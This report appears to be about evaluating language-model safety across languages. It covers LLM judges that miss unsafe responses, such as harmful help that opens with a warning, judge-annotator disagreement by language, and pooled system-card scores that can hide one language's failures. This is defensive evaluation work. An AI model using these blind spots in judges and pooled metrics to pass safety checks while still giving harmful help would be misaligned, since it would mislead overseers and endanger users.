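A sample of 30,000 responses is too large for most teams to read, so they use a language model as the judge. If the judge detects only a share s of unsafe responses, the chance that it flags none in a sample of n rises to (1 − sp)ⁿ, where p is the true rate of unsafe responses. The 95% upper limit on p then becomes about 3/(sn).

| Unsafe responses the judge catches | Limit after no reported failures in 300 | Prompts needed for a 1% limit |
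|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 299 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 373 |
| 50% | 2.0% | 598 |
| 20% | 5.0% | 1,497 |

If the judge misses half the failures, testing 100 languages would take almost 60,000 prompts instead of 30,000. Adding prompts helps only if the developer knows roughly how many failures the judge misses, and the usual measure, agreement with human annotators, doesn't show this. If 50 of 1,000 responses are unsafe, a judge that calls every response safe agrees with the annotators 95% of the time.

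In the joint exercise, the judge and the annotators disagreed on 18.9% of Japanese responses, 15.0% of Telugu, 10.6% of Mandarin, 8.9% of Farsi, 8.3% of French and 6.7% of Korean. Japanese had the highest disagreement rate and Mandarin the third highest, so a developer can't assume that a judge is reliable in a language just because there is a lot of training data for it. An early announcement of the results, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), had singled out languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi.

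The judge and the annotator disagreed most often about responses that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one example, a user with a lock of a named person's hair asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained the requirements for the sample and advised consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this as factual and suitably cautious, while the annotator thought its tone and detail encouraged the test. In Cantonese, the judge also accepted responses that encouraged wrongdoing as long as they gave no detailed steps, and both kinds of error make a model look safer than it is.

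Aziz's team found a similar bias when they checked their own judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, against human labels for 600 responses. The judge agreed with the human labels 92.5% of the time, but it wrongly reported refusals more often than it missed them. The published scores imply that at least a sixth of the responses it labelled as refusals were not refusals.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends validating a judge separately for each language and cultural context. One way is to give it responses that native speakers have already marked unsafe, including some that open with a warning. A judge that caught all 50 such responses could still be missing up to 5.8% of failures, by the same calculation as before. Human labels are also imperfect, since annotators in the joint exercise sometimes changed their minds when they saw a prompt again, and most languages had few reviewers. The Forum therefore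 wants developers to publish how often their raters disagreed.

### What a pooled score hides

Developers' safety reports often give much less detail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on September 1, covers harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. The table shows the share of responses that did not assist with the harm and the share of harmless requests the model refused, but each figure combines all seven languages.

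| Model | Harmless responses, no system prompt | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, no system prompt | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

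Reporting refusals of harmless requests is good practice, and it rules out that these models score well by refusing everything. The grading was deliberately strict, and Anthropic attributes most of Fable 5.1's lower score without a system prompt to requests about illegal drugs, where the model tended to refuse the explicit request and then add practical details meant to reduce harm.

However, you can't tell much about any one language from the combined score. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 failed on 5.33% of prompts across the seven languages. If each language supplied the same number of prompts, the seven failure rates add up to 7 × 5.33, or 37.3 percentage points. All seven might be close to 5%, or six might be 2% and the seventh 25.3%. If six languages had no failures, the seventh would have a failure rate of 37.3%.

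The claude.ai score sets a tighter limit on how often the model could fail in any one language. The failure rates for the seven languages add up to 3.3 percentage points, so none can be above 3.3%. But 16 policy areas in seven languages make 112 combinations. If these were equally large, the model could fail on more than half of the prompts in one combination, such as self-harm in Hindi, and still score 99.53% overall.

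Pooling also can't reveal anything about untested languages. Of the seven tested, four are high-resource and three are medium-resource by the Common Crawl measure, so inherited safety doesn't usually fail in any of them. Testing only these seven would not have shown Claude Haiku 4.5's gap in African languages.

For these reasons the Frontier Model Forum recommends breaking results down by language, dialect or script where relevant, type of harm, and the method used to provoke the response, rather than reporting a single overall score. It also recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, because a failure may lie in the model or in the filters around it, which need different fixes. Anthropic's card partly does this by showing scores with and without the claude.ai system prompt. A company that builds a Hindi service on the model without a similar prompt should expect a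 result closer to the lower score.

Single requests are also an easier test than longer conversations. On child safety, Fable 5.1 without a system prompt gave harmless responses to 99.90% of single requests but behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of longer conversations. With the claude.ai prompt, it behaved appropriately throughout all of the longer conversations. The card lists the languages used for the single requests but not for the conversations.

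Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that the model gave harmless responses slightly less often than Opus 5, again mainly because of its responses about illegal drugs. When tested as an agent without the production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, although its chat results were broadly similar to Opus 5's. By November 9, Anthropic had also replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, which it describes in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). With releases this frequent, a multilingual test has to be easy enough to repeat every couple of months.

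### Usefulness to an attacker and moral judgement

For the most dangerous subjects, whether a model helped matters more than whether it refused. The Frontier Model Forum recommends measuring how much a response adds to what a user could already do with other resources, such as a web search in the same language. A garbled Telugu answer about a pathogen may add nothing. A fluent answer that seems low-risk in one country may pose a serious risk in another with weaker controls on biological materials. Judging this takes people who know both the language and the science, and the Forum lists the shortage of such people among the main obstacles.

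Refusal tests also don't measure moral judgement. A model could refuse to help with the same crimes in every language and still give an English speaker and a Swahili speaker different advice about whether to report a relative's theft. To test for this, a developer could give the model the same 200 dilemmas twice in English and once in Swahili. If the two sets of English answers agree on 92% of dilemmas and the English and Swahili answers agree on 90%, the language makes little difference. If the English and Swahili answers agree on only 70%, the language is changing many of the model's judgements. The dilemmas have to be ones that reasonable people disagree about, because a model will probably answer easy questions, such as whether murder is wrong, the same way in any language it understands.

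A judgement can carry over to another language and still be a bad one, so even if agreement were high, speakers of each language would have to assess the answers. Some differences are legitimate. In one prompt, the joint exercise counted the use of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as a possible copyright violation. The Cantonese reviewers were judging responses for Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright had expired at the start of 2016, so the request was no longer a fair test of misuse. The right answer depended on where the user lived, which a model can't reliably infer from the language of the prompt.
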